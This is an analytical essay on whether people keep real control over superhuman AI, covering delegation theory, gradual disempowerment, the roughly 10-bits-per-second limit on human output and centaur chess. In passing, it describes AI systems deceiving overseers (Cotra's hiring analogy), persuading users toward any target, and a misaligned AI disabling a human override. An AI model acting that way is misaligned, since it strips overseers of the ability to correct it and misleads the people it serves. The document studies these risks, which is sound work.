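Sometimes the person wanted the café all along but couldn't put it into words. In that case, a machine that guessed well enough could skip the conversation. The case for human participation is stronger when the conversation makes a vague wish more definite, and strongest when it changes what the person wants.

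One objection is that a very capable AI might predict the change as well. Fourati and colleagues answer that small errors build up over a long exchange. If the AI predicted each step correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would get 20 steps in a row right only about 36% of the time. But the AI needs to predict only the end, and many different conversations could lead to the same café, which weakens this answer. Their better answer is that a person who was offered the café immediately might reject it, because they wouldn't have made the comparisons that would lead them to like it.

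The AI could avoid this by adding an explanation that persuades the person. Fourati and colleagues say that this would still be joint work, compressed into "a single persuasive exchange". Even if the person still takes part in this way, they lose most of their influence. If the AI can find an argument that will persuade the person to accept any target it selects, anyone who knows what the AI selected can predict that the person will approve. By Douer and Meyer's measure, the person's share of the decision is then close to zero.

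Fourati and colleagues warn of "target collapse", in which an AI narrows the options too early and different people end up wanting much the same thing. They accept that an AI involved in forming people's aims will always influence them, but they object to influence that makes a person less able to notice it, challenge it or change course.

The third ground, emergence, would still hold if machines were better at everything, but it depends on a prior decision that people's aims should count. Fourati and colleagues limit their argument to targets that rest on a person's own evaluations. An AI could also look at drafts and revise its standards, and if the AI's standards were the ones that mattered, nobody would need to ask a person. So emergence can't replace the authority claim, but it explains why people who have authority would need to stay involved instead of writing down their wishes once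 and leaving.

### Directing work that one cannot judge

The main objection to the authority claim is that people who can't judge the work can't direct it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but limited control of it. A country's president has real authority over only a few of the executive branch's decisions.

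In their model, a principal, the person with the right to decide, hires an agent to find and propose a project. With probability E, the principal learns what every project is worth and picks the best one for herself, which has value B. Otherwise she knows too little to choose and does best to approve whatever the agent proposes, for fear of picking something worse. The agent knows the projects with probability e, and the agent's favourite is worth, on average, a fraction α of B to the principal. Leaving aside the cost of her own effort, she can expect:

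E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Suppose the agent is an AI that always knows the projects, so e is 1, and the best project is worth 100 to the principal.

| How often the principal can judge for herself | Result if the AI's favourite is worth 90 to her | Result if it is worth 30 to her |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 90.5 | 33.5 |
| 50% of the time | 95 | 65 |

A principal who can rarely judge the AI's proposals does well or badly according to how closely its aims match hers, even though she can always overrule it. The formula also shows why she might stop trying to understand the work. Being able to judge 50% of the proposals instead of 5% gains her only 4.5 if the AI's aims are close to hers, but 31.5 if they are not. If she wrongly believes they are close, she will see little reason to check and may never discover her mistake.

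The model leaves out the worst case because it assumes that the agent's favourite project is, on average, worth something to the principal. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, has an analogy that doesn't make this assumption, summarised in the podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra on accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*. An eight-year-old orphan inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can set a work trial or an interview but can't see résumés or check references, and many people apply, for all sorts of reasons. The child has full formal authority, but a dishonest candidate can get the job just by impressing the child.

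Defenders of the claim that people would keep the final say can reply that people already direct experts they can't match. They have the work audited, consult competing advisers, and limit their own decisions to setting goals.

Audits can work because checking is often easier than doing. Licklider found that he could read a graph in seconds after spending hours plotting it. Designers can make checking easier still. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) presents Decision2Care, a medical AI agent that can choose only from a preset list of actions. It records the evidence available at each stage and the probability it assigned to each option. A clinician can use the record to approve, change or reject an order, and reviewers can later go through a missed diagnosis step by step. The evaluation used past cases, so it can't show whether having the record changes clinicians' decisions.

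*Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture* (Ivanković, 2015) explains that in Christiano's theory of democracy, citizens remain in the "driver's seat" as long as they choose society's basic aims and the trade-offs between them. Experts work out the means. For example, an economist explains a policy to an analyst, who explains it to politicians and journalists, who explain it to voters. Each understands enough of what the previous person knows to pass on the main reasons for and against the policy. Experts with different outlooks take part in the debate, which helps stop any one group from taking over.

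Delegation can increase control. Christiano argues that even the least powerful citizens are likely to have more power under representative government than under direct democracy, because direct democracy does not divide labour and so makes bad decisions. By the same reasoning, someone who tells capable machines which few things matter most might get more of what they want than someone who insists on deciding everything.

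Experts can still influence citizens who decide only the goals. Ivanković points out that people may choose differently when someone describes the same options differently, so whoever frames the choice can affect the aims that citizens express. An AI that prepares the options for its user can have the same influence. A rival adviser could help by describing the options in another way.

The reply is weakest where it relies on other people who understand the work. A patient who doubts one surgeon can ask another, and voters can learn something about economics because economists check each other. If machines surpass all human experts, the second opinion must come from another machine, and a human auditor will be in much the same position as the patient. Two AI systems may also share a fault if they come from the same company or learned from the same data. If two advisers each err in 5% of cases,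 both will be wrong in only 0.25% of cases when their errors are independent, but in 5% when they err in the same cases. Their agreement will then make the person more confident without making the advice more reliable.

People could still judge the machines by their results. Patients often know whether they feel better, and voters notice when prices rise. This works fairly well when the results come quickly and people can reverse the decision, but it protects them much less when the harm is slow, hard to see or permanent.

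## The case for decline: the human part shrinks until it no longer matters

People who expect decline agree with Musk that machines will far outgrow people, but doubt that joining with a machine would save the human part. They have three reasons. The brain may be unable to use a faster link. Even if it can, the human part stays roughly the same size while the machine part grows. And hybrids that wait for their human may lose to those that don't. The first reason applies mainly to implants, while the other two apply equally to someone who directs a hundred agents from a desk.

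### Whether the brain could use a faster link

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more capable than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that healthy people will use brain implants to think better any time soon. Implants can cause infection and bleeding, and the electrodes can shift. In one study he cites, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on tests of verbal fluency and attention. Someone with a severe disability may reasonably take such risks, but a healthy person would want a large benefit in return. Bostrom thinks people could get most of the likely benefits from a computer outside the body, using their eyes and hands.

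Bostrom's deeper objection would apply even if the surgery were perfect. By his figure, the retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain specialises in extracting meaning from them. An implant that delivered more data would not make people think or learn much faster, because the same brain would still have to interpret it. Speeding up that step would mean upgrading almost the whole brain. He calls a device that could do this a "whole brain prosthesis" and says it would be artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human mental abilities. It could run in a metal case outside the body, so no surgery would be needed.

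This is a strong argument against becoming superintelligent by connecting the brain to a computer, which was Bostrom's subject. It is weaker against staying in control, since people can direct things cleverer than themselves. Bostrom also writes mostly about information going into the brain, whereas Musk complains mostly about information coming out, which is far slower. Faster output helps someone who already knows which plan they prefer and only needs to send the answer. But if they first need a minute to understand the plans, sending the answer in a millisecond instead of two seconds saves little time.

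In *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), the neurologist Mijail Serruya makes a similar case, addressed to investors in consumer brain implants. Bonobos and humans have eyes, ears and hands of similar speed and precision, and their minds differ because their brain circuits differ. "A bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo", he writes. This is a good argument against the idea that more channels alone would make people cleverer, but Musk's plan also connects the brain to an AI. A bonobo connected to a helpful AI might get much more of what it wants, though it is hard to say whether the bonobo would be directing anything.

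Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to AI research and development, think implants will come too late. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares augmented people to cyborg horses. Engineers could in principle build a cyborg horse that keeps up with a racing car, but nobody with 1908 technology could have built one in time to compete with the Model T. Researchers still don't know how the brain stores beliefs and skills, so they can't load new ones into it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that if researchers began to find out, AI developers might use the half-understood results before the biologists finished. Neuralink's slow progress since 2017 fits their view.

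Even if the brain could use a faster link, something would still have to align the machine's goals with the person's. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, niplav looked for a clear account of how merging would do this, found none, and tried to reconstruct one. In the simplest version, the AI presents possible outcomes, the implant reads how much the person likes each, and the AI pursues the favourites. Reading a person's ultimate aims directly from the brain would be better, but niplav doubts that brains store these separately from plans and habits.

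Alternatively, the person could take over the part of the machine's thinking most likely to go wrong, such as long-term planning, or follow its reasoning as it happens and object to bad steps. The person could also have the power to override whatever the machine does. But an AI with different aims would then have a reason to disable the override, since the person could use it to block those aims.

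niplav's main complaint is that merging, as its advocates usually describe it, is just faster interaction. Apart from reading aims directly from the brain, people could do most of it at a keyboard, only more slowly. A link that can write to the brain also adds a danger. People have long experience of others trying to manipulate them through speech, but niplav sees no sign that the brain can withstand hostile signals sent straight to its neurons. Someone may still find a mechanism that works. After collecting the arguments, niplav rated research on brain interfaces about 1.5 times as valuable as before, but admitted not having thought much about the number.

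### Dilution

A link to the brain would improve a person's abilities only by some fixed factor, as niplav points out, while AI keeps improving. The dilution argument follows this through to its limit. Let h be the amount of thinking that the human part does and m the amount that the machine part does, in some common unit:

human share of the thinking = h / (h + m)

If the two parts start out equal, the human share is 50%. After the machine part has doubled ten times, the human share is about 0.1%, and after twenty doublings it is about one part in a million. A link that made the person ten times as capable would delay this decline by only a little over three doublings. As long as the machine part keeps growing and the human part does not, the human share tends to zero.

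Kurzweil predicts non-biological intelligence trillions of trillions of times more powerful than a human brain, which would take about 80 doublings. In *The Artilect War*, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis gives the same ratio for machines he thinks technology will make possible this century. To show that this is physically possible, he imagines, in Vice's *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, a grain of sand in which every atom holds one bit and can switch a trillion times a second. He estimates that the grain could compute more than a whole human brain. De Garis was comparing people with separate machines, but the ratio would be the same if the machine were part of a hybrid.

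The arithmetic is right, but a person's share of the thinking does not determine their share of control. Before computers, a payroll clerk could do every calculation in the wages office and have no say over anyone's pay. Suppose an AI spends a month designing two hospitals and a mayor picks one of them. The mayor contributes one bit, yet has complete causal influence over which of the two the town builds. If the AI did a thousand times as much computation on each design, the mayor's influence over that choice would be the same.

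A better version of the argument is based on the number of decisions. Suppose a person can make 100 considered choices a day. If the hybrid makes 10,000 decisions a day, the person makes 1% of them, and if it makes 10 million, the person makes 0.001%. This small share doesn't have to matter if the person's choices govern the rest, as one line of instructions about students could govern all of a research leader's correspondence, but it matters a great deal if the person can't tell which 100 decisions are important, or if the machine selects which decisions they see.

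An early reply to Musk in The Conversation describes a similar difficulty in military hybrids. The obvious job for the human brain there is to check that decisions are ethical, but it would be checking inferences drawn from more data than it could comprehend. So dilution threatens control only where the person can no longer find or understand the choices that matter.

### Selection

Suppose two firms of equal size use the same AI. In one, a person reviews the AI's important decisions, which prevents some mistakes but costs more in delay than it saves. That firm grows by 5% a year, while the firm without reviews grows by 8%. After 25 years, the firm without reviews is twice as large. This can happen even if nobody wants to remove people and the AI doesn't resist them. The reviewer may keep all their influence within the slower firm, but that firm matters less and less.

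The argument applies only once the person hinders the hybrid more than they help it. While the machine is the weaker partner, it limits what the pair can do. niplav expects this to reverse when the AI surpasses humans in most of the skills a task needs. The person would then hold the pair back, because they think more slowly and because someone has to translate the machine's increasingly alien ideas into human terms.

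Decline through competition could be slow or sudden. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that combine people and AI, allows for both. In the slow case, firms gradually reduce their human share as AI improves. In the sudden case, firms are already either all human or all machine, and a small improvement in AI can eliminate the human ones at once. The sudden case is especially bad for advocates of partnership because mixed firms never do best in it.

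The best-known account of where this could lead is by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They are concerned with whole societies, and their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems on their side deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems need human labour and thought to function.
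3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Losses in one system spread to others. For example, those who gain economic power can use it to change the law, and the new law can bring them more economic power.
6. People could eventually lose the ability to influence what happens to them, permanently.

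The second and most original step is that a government has to keep enough people willing to cooperate when it needs workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out its orders. This need protects citizens, but they seldom notice it because they have never lived without it. A government that could collect its revenue from machines and use machines to enforce its laws would have less reason to care what its citizens thought, even if it still held elections.

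Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even what they need to live. Competition makes the loss of influence hard to stop, because a company or country that keeps people in its decisions may fall behind one that doesn't. The proposed remedies include measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's influence, and strengthening the institutions through which people exercise their own.

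*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls the loss permanent only if people also have no realistic way of regaining their influence. They might still hold formal authority, just as a person in a hybrid might keep a veto after losing the knowledge or means to use it.

Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe AI replacing people, but the same pressure could affect hybrids first. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue that people will probably have to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI working alone. If the winning teams are those whose output no longer reflects their human members' values, much important work could drift away from human values while people are still nominally doing it.

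Sharma and colleagues also found a way the market might favour such teams. They searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for ones that could distort users' beliefs or values or lead users to act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained its AI to win such ratings could encourage what its users would later regret. However, a thumbs-up records only a user's reaction at the time, and the researchers did not test whether such users outcompete anyone.

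### Objections to gradual disempowerment

The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), asks when humans were ever in control. He expects AI to be fairly decentralised, with many human owners, and sees no reason why AI systems in China and America would collude against people. This doesn't really answer Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument relies on competition, not collusion. Cowen's better point is that a lone individual already has almost no bargaining power against a united society, yet societies rarely gang up on ordinary people. One possible reply is that individuals are safe partly because their society depends on millions of others like them, and AI would end that dependence.

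Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that some would still own capital. AI could invest it for them, and governments could tax any income that went to AI systems. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. If their AI advisers were truthful, these leaders would see the danger coming, and they are few enough to agree on a way to avoid it. Davidson thinks everyone could lose power only if AI were misaligned (had aims its makers did not intend) or something much less likely happened. Otherwise, he expects power to end up with a small number of people.

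In that outcome, the owners would keep real influence, so the claim that all humans lose control would be false. But most people in hybrids would still have no real influence, so this would be little comfort to them.

Kulveit answered that formal power can stop being real power. Britain still collects taxes in the name of the King, who now has very little say over them. A government's AI might likewise serve the institution while the people nominally in charge only approved what it did. Another participant in the exchange objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was beheaded and James II overthrown. The objection is a good one, because the monarchy shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it, but not that people would lose the power without noticing.

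Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. He thinks that if the AI were well aligned, insisting on human decisions could be like letting a ten-year-old make them. Cotra makes nearly the opposite point with her story of the orphan with a trillion-dollar company, in which a child who can't judge the candidates may hire a dishonest one. The two views are compatible because Davidson assumes that people have found a trustworthy AI, while Cotra asks how they would know. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks people could lose control even if AI faithfully followed its operators' goals. In an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he put the chance of "doom", the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80% by 2100.

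Davidson tried to construct the best case for gradual disempowerment and found it more convincing than he had expected. His scenario has about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. People who use slightly misaligned AI gain an advantage over those who don't, and they come to believe whatever justifies using it. Some people see the problem, but they tend to use less AI and start fewer companies, so their share of wealth and influence shrinks. In this scenario, competition changes what people want as well as what they can do, and they may not try to take back control.

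Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse, when societies also notice what is happening to them and push back. He expects protest, counter-protest and large differences between countries, so the decline could stall, branch or reverse. Some of this could start before the technology arrives, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money.

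Jedlička is right that nobody should treat the decline as inevitable, but people have to resist while they still have something to withhold. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and the second step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about people losing that kind of power. Resistance in one country might also just move the work to another.

### What each argument needs

If the brain argument is wrong, people could still lose their influence through competition. Of the three arguments, only selection predicts decline even where people are able to keep their influence, because hybrids that let them keep it would lose to those that don't.

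| Argument | What has to be true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of the brain | Understanding the options takes people much longer than sending their choice, and merging does not itself give the machine their aims | People direct a stronger AI much better through an implant than through a keyboard |
| Dilution | As the machine part grows, people can no longer identify or understand the decisions that matter | A few human choices go on governing the outcome however much the machine does |
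| Selection | Waiting for a person costs more than the person adds, and no law, customer or agreement makes up the difference | Hybrids that consult their human hold their own, or rules protect them from those that don't |

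## How fast a person can send and take in information

Musk's case for an implant assumes that people think faster than they can type. Bostrom and Serruya suspect that the mind itself is the main limit. Researchers can test the two ideas by measuring a person's information rate, the number of bits per second that matter to the task. This rate can be tiny even when an implant records a lot of raw signal, because most neural activity is unrelated to the choice the person is making.

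### Counting the bits in typing

A very good typist copies a manuscript at about 120 words per minute. At five characters a word, that is 10 characters per second. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character would carry log₂ 27 (about 4.8) bits, and the typist would send 48 bits per second.

But English is predictable, and most characters tell the reader very little. Anyone who has read "informatio" can guess the next letter.

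*Information Theory and Language* describes an experiment in which 683 people made more than 100,000 guesses at the next character of English texts. Their guesses implied that English carries about 1.4 bits of information per character. The best AI language models predict the next character better than people do, which lowers the estimate to just above 1 bit.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, use 1 bit per character, which gives:

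2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Meister also explained the result to The Transmitter by estimating how many different strings of letters a typist could produce in the next second. There are about 1,000, and picking one takes about 10 bits. How hard the typist hits the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. Typists also depend on the predictability of English, and they slow down sharply if they have to copy random letters.

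### About 10 bits per second in many tasks

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, found that people process information at similar rates in very different tasks. In one, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so memorizing one means taking in about 65 bits. One record-holder did this in roughly 5.5 seconds before solving the cube, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Memory champions memorize random binary digits at about 5 bits per second and the order of a shuffled pack of cards at about 18 bits per second. Professional players of the fast strategy game StarCraft produce actions at a rate of about 10 bits per second.

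Zheng and Meister list higher rates for some tasks, with 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, so "a few tens of bits per second at most" is a safer summary than exactly 10. The difference hardly matters for Musk's argument, since he hopes for a gain of many orders of magnitude.

The blindfolded solver also provides the best evidence of how much hands limit speed. The solver looked at the cube for 5.5 seconds, then took about 7 more to turn it. If hands were the main bottleneck, the turning would have taken far longer than the looking. A perfect link from brain to cube would have made this person a little over twice as fast.

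Musk could reply that these tasks miss the richness of inner life, such as a bouquet that someone can picture but not describe. Zheng and Meister call the belief in this richness the "Musk illusion". People feel that they see a whole scene sharply because they find detail wherever they look, although their vision blurs a few degrees from the centre of gaze. Similarly, someone who could have any of a thousand thoughts in the next second may feel as if they are having them all. If this is right, someone picturing a bouquet has no complete picture to send, and fills in each flower when they turn their attention to it. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and say that he "could just use a telephone".

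The prediction goes a little beyond the evidence, because all the measurements come from people acting through their bodies. The brain might contain a faster stream of plans that doesn't show up in behavior. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, doubts that such a stream runs orders of magnitude faster than behavior, but treats its speed as an open question. One reason for the doubt is that mammals' brains grew several thousandfold over evolution while their rhythms stayed much the same, perhaps because muscles kept working at the same speed. This is consistent with brains having evolved to match the speed of their bodies, but it doesn't prove that they couldn't go faster.

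Nobody knows what causes the limit. People seem able to follow only one line of thought at a time, and a shortage of neurons doesn't obviously explain this. By Zheng and Meister's count, the human prefrontal cortex alone has enough neurons to run 5,000 fruit flies. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, and called the reason they can't "a deep mystery". Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, said in the same article that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit. Removing the bottleneck can't be ruled out, since nobody has located it, but adding electrodes is not a plan for removing it.

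Far more information enters the brain than comes out. Each colour-sensing cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million or so in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. The retina then compresses the signal, so Bostrom's figure for its output is much lower, at 10 million bits per second. Zheng and Meister use a billion bits per second as the rate for the senses, which means people act on about one bit in every 100 million. This supports Bostrom's doubt that feeding in more raw data would help.

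### Why estimates for speech differ

Speech looks like an exception, at about 39 bits per second in a survey of 17 languages, nearly four times the typist's rate. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, explain that the rate is similar across languages because those with faster speakers convey fewer bits per syllable.

Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, got a much lower figure for English, an average of about 13 bits per second, or 4 bits per word. They took almost 55,000 uninterrupted twelve-word runs from recorded conversations and used an AI language model to estimate how surprising each word was, given up to half a minute of earlier talk.

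The two estimates differ because Bergey and DeDeo take context into account. "Protein" is a rare word, so someone who heard it alone would learn a lot from it, but much less if they had just heard "people need to eat more fish, which provides healthy" and half expected it. The higher estimate is calculated as if the listener knew little of what came before. Neither estimate includes tone of voice, which can completely change the meaning of a sentence.

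For a person directing an AI, the lower figure is more relevant because the AI will usually have the context. Even that figure may be too high. Bergey and DeDeo point out that a listener who predicts better than their model would find fewer bits in the same words. So as an AI gets better at predicting its user, the user's information rate can fall even if the user talks just as fast. The user's share by Douer and Meyer's measure would fall for the same reason.

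### Movement that nobody decides on

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that 10 bits per second leaves out most of what the nervous system does. As Xie and Alanwar summarise their view, the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which carries most of a person's information. Someone who trips makes dozens of corrections before having time to decide anything. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting such signals would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But he called the argument for a low limit on conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

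In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, whose company Paradromics makes high-data-rate implants, considers 14 groups of joints, each with 10 possible positions, updated 10 times a second. This very crude description of posture takes 14 × log₂ 10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second.

An implant that let a paralysed person move naturally might make good use of hundreds of bits per second. Zheng and Meister suggest that a few spoken commands to a clever robot would be enough. Angle answers that people want to control their own movements, and that not everyone wants a robot to pour beer into their mouth. He has a commercial interest in this answer, but the answer is reasonable.

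The objection matters much less for someone who hopes to steer an AI. Angle imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a ball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog. The throw takes a lot of fast, unconscious control, but choosing the hoop takes only one bit per picture. Setting goals for an AI is like choosing the hoop. The objection would matter more in a hybrid where the machine extends the body, such as a surgeon's robotic arm, because a trained person might guide every movement without deliberating.

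### What an implant records, decodes and can confirm

Advocates of merging often treat a better implant as a faster person. Jiang argues that this confuses three kinds of bandwidth:

- what the device can record, which depends on the number of electrodes and how finely they measure
- what a computer can decode from the recording, such as an intended movement or a word
- what the person can use and confirm as something they mean to say or do

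Engineers can record more brain data by adding electrodes, but the amount of useful information in it grows more slowly because the useful signal lies in noisy activity spread over much of the brain. A lot of extra recording may only make the same few commands more reliable, though that is still useful. Angle compares this to a speed camera, which needs a sharp image to read a number plate even though the number takes only a few bytes to send.

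The third depends on attention and working memory, which extra electrodes don't enlarge. A word may be active in the brain because the person is considering it among several others, or because they are reading it silently. They may also prepare a movement and then cancel it. A better decoder would pick up more of these half-formed states, giving the person more of them to accept or reject. If it offered 50 candidate sentences a second, the person would read almost none of them.

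Prediction can ease the problem for a while. Zhang (2026), in *无需逐字拼写*, reports on ChatBCI-Assist, a Rutgers University system that reads brain signals through a cap. An AI suggests whole phrases, such as a polite request for a glass of water, and the user picks one by attending to it as it flashes. In tests, users conveyed their meaning nearly three times as fast as with ordinary word prediction. Because the AI supplies the phrases, there is a separate question of whether a phrase the user picks is fully their own.

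Jiang therefore expects large early gains for people whose bodies block their output, followed by diminishing returns. Jiang expects the same pattern for information sent into the brain. A pianist's skill depends on the pianist's own hands and hearing, so copying the brain activity into someone else would not make that person a pianist. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could one day write plain facts into the brain.

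### How fast the best devices are

Speech implants have improved quickly. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on AI and brain interfaces, describes a 2023 system that turned one person's attempts to speak into text. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a man who uses his implant without researchers present and works full time. In November 2026, a team in Shanghai announced a system that uses a second implant to read the tones of Mandarin (Inside BCI, *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech*, 2026).

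Other devices need no surgery. In *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity*, Levy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a scanner to detect the brain's magnetic fields while healthy volunteers typed. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* tested a headset for moving a cursor. The best-known figure for cursor control with an implant is one that Neuralink published about Arbaugh in 2024.

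| Device and task | Result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Neuralink implant, cursor | 8.0 bits/s | Company claim, one person |
| Brainfingers headset, cursor | 0.3–0.5 bits/s, against 4.8–6.4 for a mouse | Published human test |
| Implant, intended handwriting | 90 characters per minute, or 1.5 bits/s | Published human result |
| Implant, attempted speech (2023) | 62 words per minute, 23.8% of words wrong | Published human result |
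| UC Davis implant, speech | 99% accurate over two years of daily use | Published human result, one person |
| Shanghai implants, Mandarin | 80 characters per minute, over 95% accurate; 110 for silent speech, over 90% accurate | Announcement by the team, which includes a company; one person |
| Magnetic scanner, typing | 29% of characters wrong | Published human result, 35 volunteers |

The two cursor tests calculate bits differently, so their figures are only roughly comparable. By the typing method, 62 words per minute is about 5 bits per second, before deducting the wrong words.

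A presenter speaks English at about 160 words per minute, and a very good typist manages 120. Existing aids for people who can't speak allow only 10 to 15. The 2023 implant was at least four times as fast as those aids, but it would need to be about two and a half times as fast as it was to match the presenter. That would be wonderful for a patient, but healthy people can already talk to an AI at that speed. None of these results shows an implant letting anyone communicate faster than an unimpaired person can.

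### One person's bits in a day

Suppose that someone sends 10 bits per second to a team of AI agents for eight hours, without a pause:

10 bits/s × 3,600 s/hour × 8 hours = 288,000 bits

That is 36 kilobytes, or the information in 57,600 words from a very good typist. Suppose also that the agents write 10 million tokens that day (tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model handles). A fair assumption is 4 bits per token, since Bergey and DeDeo found about that much information in a word of conversation. The agents then produce 40 million bits, and the person supplies about 0.7% as much.

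The real figure would usually be far smaller. A user who writes one 300-word instruction sends about 1,500 bits, or 0.004% of the agents' output. An implant that doubled the maximum rate would increase the figure only from 0.7% to 1.4%.

An adult reads non-fiction at about 238 words per minute, according to Xie and Alanwar. The machine's daily output of ten million tokens is roughly 7.5 million words, which would take a person about 525 hours, or 66 eight-hour working days, to read. The person therefore has to rely on samples, tests and summaries.

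These sums quantify dilution and, like the dilution argument, measure the volume of information. Most of the agents' 40 million bits may come from working out what follows from the person's 1,500. Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an entry number in a codebook that speaker and listener share. "Car" takes only a few bits to send because the listener already knows what a car is. Similarly, a short instruction can govern an enormous amount of work if the AI understands it as the person does.

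People overestimate how well their codebooks match. Xie and Alanwar cite a study that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed that the others shared their own. An instruction to make a hiring process "fair" leaves much more room for difference. The person chooses the word, but the AI's training may supply most of what it means in practice. Sending more bits would help, because the person could give examples and correct mistakes, and could do quite a lot of both in a few minutes of ordinary typing.

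Speed matters more when the right choice keeps changing. Zheng and Meister note that engineers designed roads and junctions for people, who process about 10 bits per second. Once machines do all the driving, engineers could rebuild the roads for machines that process thousands of bits per second, and people would have to keep off them. A person could still choose a car's destination, but would be too slow to choose its response to each hazard.

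The form of the question also limits what a person can send. A yes or no carries at most one bit, and less if the answer is predictable. The programmers who approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests send only about 0.19 bits with each answer, for an observer who knows only that overall rate. They reject 39% of its plans, so an answer about a plan carries about 0.96 bits. That is about as much as five answers to permission requests, and a decision on a plan affects the whole job.

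A series of yes-or-no answers can convey a lot when the questions are well chosen. In the game Twenty Questions, each good question halves the remaining possibilities, so 20 answers can pick out one thing from about a million. If the answers were as predictable as those to the permission requests, a person would need to give more than 50 to send 10 bits. In most hybrids the AI decides what to ask, and a person who can only say yes or no can't choose an option the AI doesn't offer.

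## What centaur chess shows about human skill beside a stronger machine

A slow human partner is still useful if they notice things the machine misses. Chess has the longest record of people working with a machine that plays better than they do. Players began teaming up with chess programs, known as engines, nearly three decades ago, soon after a computer first beat a world champion in a match. People seldom dispute who won a chess game.

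### From León to the Ultimate Challenge

In May 1997 Kasparov lost a six-game match to IBM's computer Deep Blue, 3½–2½. In June 1998 he played a match in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult the engine Fritz 5. Each had an hour per game, and the match ended 3–3. Since both players had the same help, the match couldn't show whether a centaur plays better than an engine alone.

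The freestyle tournaments that began in 2005 came closer to testing that, because people, engines and centaurs could all enter. Grandmasters took part, but two American amateurs who were good with chess software won the first one. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that centaurs consistently came first in the eight tournaments held between 2005 and 2008, although engines were already better than the best people. One of the eight winners, Zorchamp, played with the chess computer Hydra, and it isn't clear how much a person added to it.

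According to *Chess AI Implications Other Fields*, Kasparov concluded from the amateurs' victory that a weak human with a machine and a better process beat a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, was "superior to a strong human + machine + inferior process". Only the first comparison, between a centaur and an engine, can show whether the person adds anything. The second is between centaurs, and it implies that working methods matter more than chess strength.

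The claim about centaurs playing other centaurs has held up well. In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) followed 112 players through conventional, centaur and engine tournaments between 2000 and 2017. In engine tournaments, people choose and adjust the engine but leave the moves to it. Draws became more common as the machine's part grew, from 39% of conventional games to 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games.

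In conventional games, a chess rating one standard deviation (183 points) higher raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. In centaur games, the same rating advantage had no detectable effect on winning and a negligible effect on losing. The engine's rating made no detectable difference either, probably because anyone could get a strong engine free or for about $60.

The players in the sample had an average rating of about 1,800, and their engines averaged 3,155. Under the standard rating formula, a player's expected score against an opponent rated D points higher is:

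1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

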